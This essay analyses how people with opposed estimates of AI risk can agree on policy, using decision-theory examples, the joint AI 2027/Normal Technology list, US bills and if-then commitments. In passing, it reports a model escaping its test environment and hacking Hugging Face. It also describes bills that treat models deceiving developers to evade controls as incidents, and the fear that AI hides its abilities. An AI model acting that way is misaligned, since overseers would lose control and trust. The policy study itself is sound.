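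Two of their examples show the difference. In the first, Ann thinks there is a two-thirds chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, and Bill thinks there is a one-third chance. They each bet a dollar on whether it will. Ann can expect to gain only if the chance is above one half, and Bill only if it is below, so no shared belief could justify the bet to both.

In the other example, Agnes needs $1 million for a company that she thinks has a 90% chance of succeeding and making $10 million. Barry puts the chance at 30% but invests the money in return for half the profit. By his estimate, the deal is worth 0.3 × $5 million − 0.7 × $1 million, or $0.8 million, to him. He would accept if he thought the chance of success was anything above one in six, and Agnes, who no longer has any money at stake, would accept however small she thought the chance was. The deal therefore doesn't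 depend on the difference between their estimates.

An AI law could have the same structure as the duel. Suppose a bill would create an AI agency and let it decide whether to allow open models. One legislator cares most about free access to AI, and another about keeping powerful models in few hands. Each is 80% sure that their own party will appoint the head of the agency. Both value a friendly head at 10, a hostile one at −30 and having no agency at 0. Each votes for the bill because they expect to gain 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30, or 2. At even odds, each would expect to lose 10. The bill fails the no-betting condition because each legislator needs more than a 75% chance of a friendly head, and they can't both have one. The legislators are betting against each other on who will control the appointment, though a newspaper would probably report the vote as a rare cross-party consensus.

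The agreement between the optimist and the pessimist on transparency passes the test easily, because each would still support transparency if they held the other's credence. Applying the test requires knowing how much each outcome matters to them, but not their actual credences. That is useful because many people in the field, like Yann LeCun, won't give a probability.

However, a bet can meet the condition if someone adds a large enough benefit for both sides, so a popular bill may contain a section that would fail on its own. *Regulation based on differences in beliefs* shows that this is hard to avoid. Suppose a regulator must allow all trades between people with identical beliefs, any combination of unrelated trades of that kind, and each part of any combination it allows. The only policy that always meets these three requirements is to allow everything.

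Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues (2014), in *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs*, propose a stricter test, under which everyone must prefer the change whichever person's beliefs are used to evaluate it. Transparency also passes this test. Gilboa and Samuelson, in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, argue by contrast that the original condition may be too narrow for people who have no precise probabilities.

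People without precise probabilities may also decline to object to a change, which is even weaker evidence than active support. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) describes two politicians, Ann and Bob, considering a reform. In one possible future, Ann gains 30 and Bob loses 70. In the other, the amounts are reversed. Both think the chance of either future could be anything from 20% to 80%. Neither is willing to say that the status quo is at least as good, because if their preferred future had an 80% chance, the reform would have an expected value of 10 for them. But in either future, one of them loses more than twice what the other gains.

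### When everyone's conclusion conflicts with their reasons

A group can also agree on a conclusion that conflicts with the average of its members' answers to the underlying questions. Suppose a licensing law is worth passing only if the chance that AI is dangerous, multiplied by the chance that the law would work, is above 15%. One adviser puts these chances at 80% and 10%, and another puts them at 10% and 80%. Both arrive at 8% and advise against the law. If the minister instead averages their answers to each question, both averages are 45% and their product is about 20%, so the minister passes a law that both advisers reject.

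The minister might even be right to overrule the advisers. If one is an expert on AI and the other on regulation, the minister could take the 80% each gives on their own subject and multiply the two to get 64%. The advisers' shared conclusion would then be weak evidence, because each reached it by guessing about the other's subject. If each adviser knows as much as the other about both subjects, the minister has less reason to overrule them.

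Averaging can't overturn a unanimous decision to accept a policy of this kind. Call the advisers' estimates of the danger p₁ and p₂, and their estimates of success q₁ and q₂. If both accept, then p₁q₁ and p₂q₂ are each above 0.15. The average of two positive numbers is never less than the square root of their product, so

(p₁ + p₂)/2 × (q₁ + q₂)/2 ≥ √(p₁p₂) × √(q₁q₂) = √(p₁q₁ × p₂q₂) > 0.15

This supports the insurance argument, which is about agreement to act. But the proof assumes that a higher estimate on either question always makes the policy more attractive. Suppose the two legislators voting on the AI agency now both want strict rules if AI is dangerous and loose rules if it isn't. One thinks it 90% likely that AI is dangerous and 90% likely that the agency will be strict. The other puts both at 10%. Each sees an 82% chance that the rules will suit the danger (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1)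 and votes for the agency. Averaging their estimates gives 50% on both questions, and so only a 50% chance that the rules will suit the danger. The bill still passes the no-betting condition, because either legislator's beliefs would persuade both to vote for it. The condition therefore does not rule out every agreement that rests on opposite expectations.

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit studied a similar problem, known as the discursive dilemma, in groups that vote yes or no. It can arise in a committee whose members will support a law only if they answer yes to three questions:

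| | Is AI dangerous? | Would the law work? | Is it affordable? | Pass the law? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First member | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Second member | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third member | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The committee rejects the law unanimously, but it would pass the law if it voted on each question separately, because a majority answers yes to every one. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure that treats all members alike and all questions alike can always avoid such contradictions. Here too, unanimous support is safer than unanimous rejection, because each member who supports the law must have answered yes to every question. If optimists and pessimists both oppose a policy, it is worth asking them why before dropping it.

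### Whether the agreement will last

New evidence may end even a sound agreement. Evidence about the probability of disaster can't end an agreement on transparency, which is better than doing nothing whatever that probability is. But it can end an agreement on a policy with a break-even probability of 0.5%. Suppose AI develops for several years in a way that is three times as likely if no catastrophe is coming as it is if one is. Both people should then divide their odds of disaster by three. The optimist's probability falls from 1% to about 0.34%, and the pessimist's falls from 30% to 12.5%. The optimist now wants to repeal the policy while the pessimist wants to keep it, even though they interpreted the evidence in the same way.

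Stix and Maas call such agreements brittle. People who have set aside their reasons may not know which discovery will divide them, or when. They could tell each other at the start what would change their minds, but that would mean having part of the debate they had hoped to avoid.

Vague wording causes trouble sooner. Stix and Maas say that an agreement on a certification scheme that names its safety tests leads to action, while an agreement that developers should "ensure responsible AI development" may not. They call the vague kind the worst of both worlds because it discourages people from discussing their differences and produces no policy.

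Suppose a law requires AI companies to take every "reasonable" precaution, and a regulator has to decide whether that includes one that would remove a tenth of the risk at a cost of 50 units. As before, the optimist values such a precaution at 10 units and the pessimist at 300, so whoever applies the law will decide the question it left open. If each side voted for the law because it expected to appoint the regulator, their agreement is like an agreement to duel, in which each side accepts because it expects to win. Specific tests avoid this problem, although they may need frequent revision as AI changes.

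People may also refuse a policy they like because they fear it will lead to one they don't. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh pointed out in 2003 that a first step can make a later one easier to carry out. A register of gun owners, for example, would help a government that later decided to confiscate guns. Similarly, an agency that audits AI models would already have much of the staff and information it needed to license them.

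This fear doesn't have to be strong to prevent an agreement. The optimist gains 1.04 units from moving from doing nothing to transparency but would lose 10.34 if transparency then gave way to licensing. The optimist should therefore refuse transparency if it seems to raise the chance of licensing by more than about 10 percentage points. The pessimist would welcome that chance but worries that modest rules will satisfy the public and prevent stronger ones. The pessimist should hold out if refusing transparency now would give more than a 20% chance of getting licensing instead.

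The optimist has good reason to worry if the agreement is only a truce in Rawls's sense, because the pessimist prefers licensing and would probably vote for it after winning an election. A clause that ends the rules on a fixed date unless legislators renew them might reassure the optimist a little, but a legislature usually can't stop a later one from passing stricter rules.

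## What optimists and pessimists about AI have agreed on

In November 2025, two teams with opposed views of AI's future published a list of policies they both support. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen had co-written *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and then quickly transforms the world. Narayanan and Kapoor had written *AI as Normal Technology*. The list appears in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, an essay on Asterisk magazine's blog, and is the fullest test so far of whether the two camps can agree on specific policies.

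The essay grew out of a two-day workshop in July 2025, hosted by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. There, Larsen, Kapoor and Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist from neither team, looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. Carlini then brought the two teams together and wrote a first draft, which the others revised until it represented their views. As in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study, the two sides disagreed mostly about the more distant future.

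### The six policy points

Both teams consider alignment unsolved, meaning that nobody knows how to train AI systems to behave reliably as people intend. They want more research on it, and they want people to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and give none enough power to cause a catastrophe. They differ over how long other safeguards will work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect other methods of control to help manage AI's effects. The *AI 2027* team accepts this for weaker systems but expects such controls to fail as AI becomes superhuman, so it thinks solving alignment will then be extremely important.

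The teams also agree that current AI systems should not have autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decision-making. The *AI 2027* team adds in a footnote that it may make sense to hand over important decisions one day, after rigorous proof that an AI system is aligned or under adequate control. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that people will continue to do the work of controlling AI.

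The essay records no disagreement on transparency and auditing. Both teams want the law to make developers of the most advanced AI disclose their safety measures, and they want independent auditors to test systems during training as well as at the end. They also want developers to release detailed reports on why they believe their systems are safe. Finally, they support stronger protection for whistleblowers and a legal safe harbour for independent safety researchers.

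Optimists and pessimists also have no recorded disagreement about the value of AI expertise in government. Officials who understand AI could test models, especially where national security is at stake, and coordinate defences that AI companies cannot put in place themselves.

More surprisingly, the *AI 2027* side agrees that AI's spread through the economy is generally good. It brings immediate benefits, teaches people about AI's strengths and weaknesses, and lets defenders prepare for AI-enabled attacks. The essay adds that this does not mean "ramming AI into everything as fast as possible". Elsewhere, Narayanan and Kapoor have gone further and recommended open models and more competition between AI companies, but the essay mentions neither.

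AI companies plan to automate their own research. *AI 2027* predicts that this will cause an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves very rapidly by building better AI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect bottlenecks, such as a lack of real-world data, to prevent one. Both teams think rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous, and they want the public to learn quickly about capabilities, safety incidents and test results.

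The list omits licences, pauses, export controls and liability. This is probably because the teams revised the draft until everyone accepted it, a process that removes whatever any one person rejects. The essay is therefore good evidence that some common ground exists, but not of what share of AI policy it covers.

Shortly before the essay appeared, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that common ground in policy matters more than agreement in beliefs. They doubted that a middle position between the two views would be coherent, because each view has its own account of how technology changes society. That is a reason to be wary of averaging the two sides' credences. They also warned that even the easy policies would be very hard to carry out, and that if governments failed at those, there was little hope for the radical measures favoured by people who fear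 superintelligence. A pessimist could take this as a reason to start with modest measures, despite the worry that these will prevent stronger ones.

### Forecasts that AI has overtaken

The rest of the essay is mostly forecasts. Both teams thought that strong AGI, defined as AI at least as good as the best people at virtually everything people can do, would probably not arrive before 2029. The *AI 2027* team only barely agreed, with median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Both teams also expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to make scientific discoveries on its own.

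AI exceeded that last forecast in 2026, when systems working largely on their own solved long-open problems in mathematics. In November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues made a narrower claim than the essay's. They concluded that AI agents still could not do open-ended research on AI, because expert reviewers had unambiguously rejected the agents' papers.

Most of the policy points still hold. The case for audits, whistleblower protection and expertise in government doesn't depend on when AI starts making discoveries, and faster progress makes it more urgent to watch for secret breakthroughs. The agreement on spreading AI through the economy is less secure. It depends partly on another shared claim, that AI will remain a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, so the *AI 2027* team would have less reason to support it if they thought strong AGI was close. The agreement about other methods of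 control covers only weaker systems. If AI keeps improving faster than both teams expected, these two agreements could end early without either side changing its principles.

### Other shared lists

Arnold and Toner (2024), in *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, had tried to reconcile a different pair of camps. These were the "doomers", who fear a future catastrophe, and the "ethicists", who object to harm that AI already does, such as through surveillance and poor working conditions. Arnold and Toner, both of CSET, thought the feud was helping technology companies to defeat regulation of any kind. They proposed that the two camps campaign together for:

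- more expertise in government;
- a better science of measuring AI systems;
- independent audits;
- public tracking of AI incidents, and disclosure by developers;
- clear liability for harm.

They suggested, for instance, that the US government require outside certification for at least some of the AI systems it buys. Most of this list reappears in the joint essay, although the disagreement there is about the future rather than present harms. Liability, the item most likely to cost developers a great deal, is missing from the essay. Arnold and Toner say the camps agree "in broad strokes" that developers of unreasonably risky AI should pay for the damage, but this leaves open what counts as unreasonable.

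A third list comes from Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), a report for policymakers published in May. It draws on workshops with more than 300 people, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, paid for it. The report describes three rival views of where AI is heading and explains how priorities would change under each:

| View | Main risks | Priorities for policy |
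|---|---|---|
| "Mirage": AI is overhyped | Fraud, wasted investment, systems that don't work | Careful purchasing, limits on inappropriate uses |
| "Normal technology": AI is powerful but spreads gradually | Over-reliance on unreliable systems, misuse by more people | Testing before high-stakes use, stronger institutions |
| "Autonomous power": AI may escape human control | Loss of control, concentration of power | Early warning of automated AI research, model security, plans for failure |

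The Federation of American Scientists names three kinds of measure that several camps could support for different reasons: better testing, more transparency and more capacity in government. Someone who thinks AI is a mirage might want tests to expose useless products, while someone who fears autonomous AI wants them to reveal dangerous abilities. Sunstein would call this an incompletely theorized agreement.

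The report's own recommendations go well beyond those three and include controls on advanced chips, security requirements for the files that contain a model's abilities, and restricted access to the most dangerous capabilities. Its stated aim is to find policies that work across a range of futures, but it also says its recommendations mainly suit a path between the second and third views. Narayanan and Kapoor hold the second view and reject nonproliferation, so they would probably oppose some of these recommendations. The proposals for resilience should be easier to accept. The report calls basic cybersecurity for hospitals, utilities and election systems a no-regrets investment, because attackers already exploit the weaknesses that AI would help them find faster.

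### California's two bills

Agreement is harder to reach on legislation than on a list, because the people who would bear the costs can fight it. California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047 in 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest AI models to be able to shut them down, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. Bengio and Hinton supported it, while LeCun and much of the AI industry opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

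A year later Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. The bill drew wider support than SB 1047, including an endorsement from Anthropic.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the same pattern in other states up to June 2026. The most demanding bills failed, and the ones that became law were more modest and mirrored existing industry practice. This makes the success of SB 53 weaker evidence of agreement between optimists and pessimists, because companies can accept a law that mostly requires what they already do without taking any view on the chance of disaster.

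The two Californian bills differed in more than strictness. Newsom objected that SB 1047 singled out models for their size and cost without considering how people would use them, and by 2025 the legislature had another year of experience with AI. SB 53 still leaves some questions open. Ziosi and twelve co-authors (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that the choices California makes in implementing it will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. The Federation of American Scientists would treat SB 53 and a similar New York law as ways to gather evidence, not yet as models for a federal law.

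### The federal proposals of 2026

In June 2026, members of Congress circulated a draft that borrowed many provisions from the state laws. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, it would also have overridden for three years state laws on the development of AI models. The FRONTIER Act followed in July, sponsored by Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte. In a statement, Obernolte's office presented it as a uniform standard that would avoid a patchwork of fifty state laws.

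The original FRONTIER Act was mainly about information. *Congress moves at tech pace* explains that developers would have had to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in the June draft. *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, lists four kinds of incident: theft of or unauthorised access to a model's files, loss of control, a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, and harm from a catastrophic risk. Only the last requires that someone has already been harmed. A new official in the Commerce Department would write the rules and license private organisations to check that companies followed them.

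*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three stronger proposals that were before Congress by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
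| Sponsors | Trahan, a Democrat | Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Two Democrats and one Republican |
| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Control over release | Power to block, but no binding federal safety standards | Approval needed before release | Government standards and power to block |
| Limits on the pace of development | No | No | The regulator could impose them |

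The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Hashim and colleagues think the Act would in effect let the regulator ban fully automated AI research. The power to halt a dangerous model would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start.

These proposals are some evidence against the idea that agreement shrinks as measures become more restrictive. The SAFE AI Act is the strictest of the three, yet it is the only one with a Republican sponsor. Obernolte, who co-led the original FRONTIER Act, is not formally on the revised version, though Trahan says they are still talking. The bills' treatment of state laws may explain this better than their strictness does. Obernolte's side had wanted a single national standard, and the revised bill leaves stronger state laws in force. In *Jacobs, Maloy,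 Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, Celeste Maloy, the SAFE AI Act's Republican sponsor, praises that bill for leaving room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards. However, one Republican is a very small sample, and none of the three proposals is law.

Support for binding rules has also grown outside Congress. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a broad coalition urged the Senate to let the government set mandatory safety standards and require independent audits. The signatories included AI safety groups, Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies. They argued that transparency would keep falling short without binding standards. But they also wrote that the most advanced AI poses "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks". The coalition is therefore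 evidence that people who are worried for different reasons can agree on restrictions, but much weaker evidence that the optimist at 1% would join them.

Recent events have probably made many people more worried about AI. A bill with sponsors from both parties would require developers to be able to shut down their AI systems, much as SB 1047 would have done. Rep. Lieu's office cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported the idea, and an incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If voters support a shutdown rule because such incidents have raised their estimates of the danger, the rule's support comes from persuasion, which the insurance argument is not supposed to need.

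Congress has sometimes responded to calls for restraint with proposals for monitoring. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which Rep. Whitesides's office presents as a direct response to that request, would have a federal centre track how far AI systems can carry out AI research themselves. This proposal is close to the last point of the joint essay. A White House task force has also given leading developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

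### Whether risk estimates predict support for policies

Politicians' positions reflect party loyalty and lobbying as well as their views on risk. A survey could test the insurance argument more directly than most of the available evidence does, by asking people how likely they think a catastrophe is and then what they think of particular policies.

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) cites a study comparing American voters with AI experts. Both groups favoured regulating AI, although the voters thought risks to society as a whole were more likely and more serious than the experts did. This fits the insurance argument only at the level of groups, because the people within each group who wanted regulation could still have been the most worried.

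People disagree even about very general statements. In a July 2023 poll of 1,001 American voters, 70% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Only about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same statement in 2024, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all signed the statement, which was easy because it does not commit anyone to a particular measure.

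Opinions about the policy itself seem to matter a good deal. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) used a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how survey answers depend on one another. Support for legal regulation depended largely on whether people thought the policies were adequate. Among those who saw AI mainly as an opportunity, support depended more on their assessment of the policies' content than on ideology, as the break-even formula would lead one to expect. However, a network of survey answers can't establish causes, and people who already favour regulation may judge existing policies more kindly.

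Survey wording makes the link to risk harder to measure. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people to place AI on a seven-point scale from "always an opportunity" to "always a risk". Someone who expects AI to cure most diseases but sees a 5% chance of extinction has no obvious place on it. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) usefully separates support for slowing AI down from support for bans. But its score for bans averages three questions, covering smarter-than-human AI, very large data centres and sentient machines, so someone who fears extinction could get the same score as someone who fears that machines might suffer.

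Experts' knowledge of AI safety may affect both their risk estimates and their policy views. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Its conclusion that unfamiliarity influences their estimates is plausible, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read about safety. Unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation, because the sceptics in the 2023 study barely changed their estimates after weeks of reading and debate.

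The surveys therefore support the claim that people who disagree about the danger can both want regulation. They do not show how much a person's estimate of the odds of disaster determines which regulations they would accept.

### Why information is easier to agree on

The measures with the widest support in the joint essay, the other shared lists and the laws that have passed mostly produce information or build capacity. Restrictions are more divisive, although the power to block dangerous models has gained support quickly in 2026. The example with four policies shows a possible reason why restrictions are more divisive.

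Without new evidence, the optimist would choose support for open models, with an expected value of 3.75, and the pessimist would choose licensing, with −19. Suppose that a monitoring programme could reveal which future was coming before the government chose. It would then choose open models in the ordinary future (+5) and licensing in the dangerous one (−40). The expected values become

Optimist: 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × (−40) = 4.55

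Pessimist: 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × (−40) = −8.5

The programme is worth 0.8 units to the optimist and 10.5 to the pessimist, so both should support it if it costs less than 0.8. The optimist gains from it in the unlikely case that AI is dangerous, and the pessimist gains in the more likely case that licensing would have been a mistake. Each would still value the programme if they held the other's view of the odds, so they aren't betting against each other.

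Real monitoring is less reliable, and its value also depends on timing. The Federation of American Scientists advises policymakers to ask whether evidence will arrive before the risks or benefits are locked in. If it comes too late to change the policy, the programme is worth nothing to either the optimist or the pessimist. Even timely evidence may not help if they interpret it differently, which is one reason to decide in advance what the government will do if a particular warning sign appears.

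## Commitments that take effect only if warning signs appear

Someone who doesn't expect a warning sign to appear gives up little by promising to act only if it does. Suppose an optimist sees a 3% chance that AI systems will ever fail a certain safety test. For the optimist, the expected burden of promising to accept strict rules after such a failure is 3% of the burden of the rules. A pessimist who thinks the failure is much more likely expects the promise to bring real protection.

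An if-then commitment is a promise to take a stated measure if a stated warning sign or AI capability appears. Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on this idea in 2023, explained it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). In his main example, the sign is a model that could guide a person without specialist training through making a chemical or biological weapon. The person has a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months to work with, and the threshold might be a chance of success above 10%. A developer whose model crosses this "tripwire" must make sure that determined users can't get such advice from it and that terrorists are very unlikely to steal it. A developer that can't do both must not release or even store the model, which probably means pausing development as the tripwire gets close.

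Karnofsky presents this as a compromise. People who expect the capability soon will expect important safeguards soon, while people who think it is very far off will expect to do little more than testing. *There Is a Solution to AI's Existential Risk Problem* notes that Hinton and Bengio, who are both on the worried side, recommended if-then commitments in a policy paper in *Science*. Researchers who wanted policy to follow the evidence proposed a blueprint matching possible developments to responses, and the newsletter Transformer pointed out that it closely resembled if-then commitments.

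### Licensing that waits for an alarm

The earlier example with four policies can show what a trigger is worth. Licensing cost 10 units in an ordinary future and reduced the loss in a dangerous one by 60. Suppose the government holds off for now, but passes a law under which licensing starts as soon as an alarm sounds. In a dangerous future, the alarm has an 80% chance of sounding early enough for licensing to do all its good. In an ordinary future, there is a 2% chance of a false alarm. Compared with doing nothing, someone with credence p values this law at

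p × 0.8 × 60 − (1 − p) × 0.02 × 10

The result is positive for anyone with a credence above about 0.4%. Licensing at once breaks even only at 14.3%.

| Value compared with doing nothing | Optimist (1%) | Pessimist (30%) |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing at once | −9.3 | +11.0 |
| Licensing on an alarm | +0.3 | +14.3 |

The optimist accepts the alarm law by a small margin, and the pessimist prefers it to immediate licensing. By waiting, the pessimist loses 3.6 units because the alarm may fail, but avoids losing almost 6.9 because licensing rarely starts in an ordinary future. Each would still support the law if they held the other's credence, so they are not betting against each other.

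Both the optimist and the pessimist would still want to keep this commitment when the time came, which avoids a common reason people break promises. The alarm is 40 times as likely in a dangerous future as in an ordinary one, so hearing it would raise the optimist's credence in a dangerous future from 1% to 29%, well above the 14.3% at which licensing becomes worthwhile. If the alarm never sounded, the pessimist's credence would fall to 8%, and the pessimist would stop wanting licensing.

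The pessimist's support depends on the assumed 80% chance of a timely alarm. Below about 62%, the pessimist would prefer immediate licensing, whereas the optimist accepts the alarm law at any chance above 33%. At 50%, the optimist would offer the alarm law and the pessimist would hold out for immediate licensing, so they would be arguing about the odds of a warning instead of the odds of disaster.

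That is some progress, because people can study how well warning systems work. They can plant flaws in AI systems and count how many the testers find, or measure how long past incidents took to come to light. But people's views on whether a warning would come in time are connected to their views on P(doom). Some people have a high P(doom) because they expect a dangerous AI to hide its abilities until nobody can stop it, so they will also think a timely alarm unlikely.

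### What waiting is worth

In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that when a choice can't be undone and better information is coming, waiting has a value that a simple comparison of expected costs and benefits leaves out. Economists call this option value, and it exists even for a planner who is not risk averse.

Arrow and Fisher were writing about the development of wild land. Suppose a dam would be worth 20 if the valley it floods is unremarkable, but would do net harm of 30 if the valley shelters a valuable species. The chance that the valley is unremarkable is 70%. Building now has an expected value of 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 30, or 5, so it looks worthwhile. But suppose a survey will settle the question within a year, and a year's delay lowers the dam's value from 20 to 18. Waiting is then worth 0.7 × 18, or 12.6, because the government can drop the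 project if the survey finds the species. If engineers could remove the dam and restore the valley at no cost, building at once would be worth 14, more than waiting. If no survey were coming, waiting would only lower the dam's value.

Supporters of caution can apply this argument to AI. The clearest example of an irreversible step is publishing a model's weights, the files that contain what it has learned. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that developers cannot recall weights after publishing them. If a warning sign appears only after thousands of people have downloaded a dangerous model, licensing may do little good.

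Forbidding AI can also be hard to undo. Repealing a ban doesn't help patients who died waiting for a treatment, and research teams may have broken up by then. Companies that hold licences will have a reason to defend the rules that keep competitors out. Option value therefore favours whichever choice is easier to reverse, which is sometimes to allow a use of AI and monitor the results.

Bengio and colleagues, a team of more than 100 experts with advisers nominated by over 30 countries, describe an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks appears slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while governments that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. If-then commitments are meant to avoid both mistakes by deciding on the response now and acting on it only if warning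 signs appear.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) built an economic model of this problem. Each sector of an economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may be harmful. If it is, the harm starts at an unknown date, and some of the sectors that switched cannot switch back. Each year without harm makes a planner more confident that none is coming. The planner should therefore adopt the technology gradually, starting where the possible damage is smallest.

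Their numerical example begins with a 20% chance that the technology is harmful. If it is, the harm takes 20 years to appear on average, and half the sectors using the technology cannot stop using it. The yearly damage is between one and five times what a sector produces. If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, against 2% for the old one, full adoption should take about 40 years. If it improves by 3.8% a year, full adoption should take almost 60. Faster improvement calls for slower adoption in the model because a more capable technology does more damage if it is harmful, and a short delay matters less when the eventual benefits are so large.

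In the slower-growth version, full adoption takes about 9 years if the starting probability of disaster is the optimist's 1% instead of 20%, and about 51 years if it is the pessimist's 30%. So both would want to adopt gradually, but they would disagree about the speed for decades. Acemoglu and Lensman say their conclusions depend on the model's assumptions and need careful interpretation. The disasters they consider include disinformation and mass unemployment. The model is a poor fit for human extinction because no sectors would be left to switch back.

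The planner in this model learns about the harm by waiting, even if no one uses the technology. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) assumes instead that harms are discovered only through use, and sooner if use is wider. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods and, if it is harmful, damage of 3, with the second period counting 90% as much as the first. Without learning, a planner should adopt AI only if harm is less than one-third likely. If the planner can reverse the decision, full adoption is best at any chance of harm up to 49%, because learning whether AI is harmful is worth the risk of one bad period. (The formula printed in the January 2024 draft has a sign error that would make this 90%.) If the decision is irreversible, a planner who thinks harm is 30% likely should adopt AI to only about 59% of its full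 extent.

The two models are compatible. People can learn from using AI to sort insurance claims and stop if it goes badly, but they would learn nothing useful from the failure of a system they could not switch off.

### What developers have done with their triggers

Anthropic published the first detailed set of if-then commitments in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months. Twelve companies published or updated such policies in 2025. These are some of the triggers that two of the companies were using that year, as Bengio and colleagues summarise them:

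| Developer | Warning sign | Promised response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "High": a model could amplify existing routes to severe harm | Add safeguards and security controls |
| OpenAI | "Critical": a model could open up unprecedented routes to severe harm | Halt further development until safeguards meet a set standard |
| Anthropic | Level 3: a model substantially increases the risk of catastrophic misuse | Apply stricter rules for release, security or both |
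| Anthropic | Level 4 and above | Not yet defined |

Some of these triggers have worked. In May 2025, Anthropic could no longer make a good case that its models posed a low risk of helping novices build weapons, so it applied its Level 3 safeguards. These include classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. Anthropic (2026) credits its policy with speeding up this work. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, agrees and explains that the safeguards needed help from many departments with other priorities. Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025 and later led the rewrite of the policy, so neither account is independent. But the safeguards exist, and other developers have introduced similar ones.

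In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a more demanding commitment. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described it as a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The original policy had said that this "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also sets public safety goals, which Anthropic will grade itself on but does not treat as binding, and requires the company to publish a risk report every three to six months.

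Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. The evidence about whether its models had crossed a threshold was often unclear, the political climate had turned against regulation, and no company could meet the highest security requirements alone. Karnofsky added that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years. Protecting the models from state-backed thieves by then would have meant pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting the models so much that the effect would have been similar. Karnofsky thought either would be a mistake unless other developers did the same.

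The promise became harder to keep as the higher thresholds, which had once seemed distant, came closer. This is a general weakness of if-then commitments. People sign them readily because they don't expect to have to act on them, so the sacrifice comes as a surprise if the warning sign appears. In the licensing example, the optimist would still keep the promise because the alarm was strong evidence and the government could bind everyone. But a company that pauses alone, on evidence its rivals don't accept, loses customers to them.

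Karnofsky anticipated this problem in 2024 and suggested escape clauses, which let a developer abandon its promise if a less careful rival is about to overtake it. Anthropic's policy always allowed revision, and Karnofsky argues that rigid promises made in ignorance can force a company to spend its effort on the wrong safeguards. This is a reasonable defence of changing the policy. Critics such as Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treat the change as a question of trust, and the licensing example suggests why trust matters. Suppose the alarm has an 80% chance of sounding in time and, if it does, a 75% chance of leading to the promised action. The chance of timely protection is then 60%, just below the 62% that the pessimist needs, so the pessimist goes back to demanding licensing at once.

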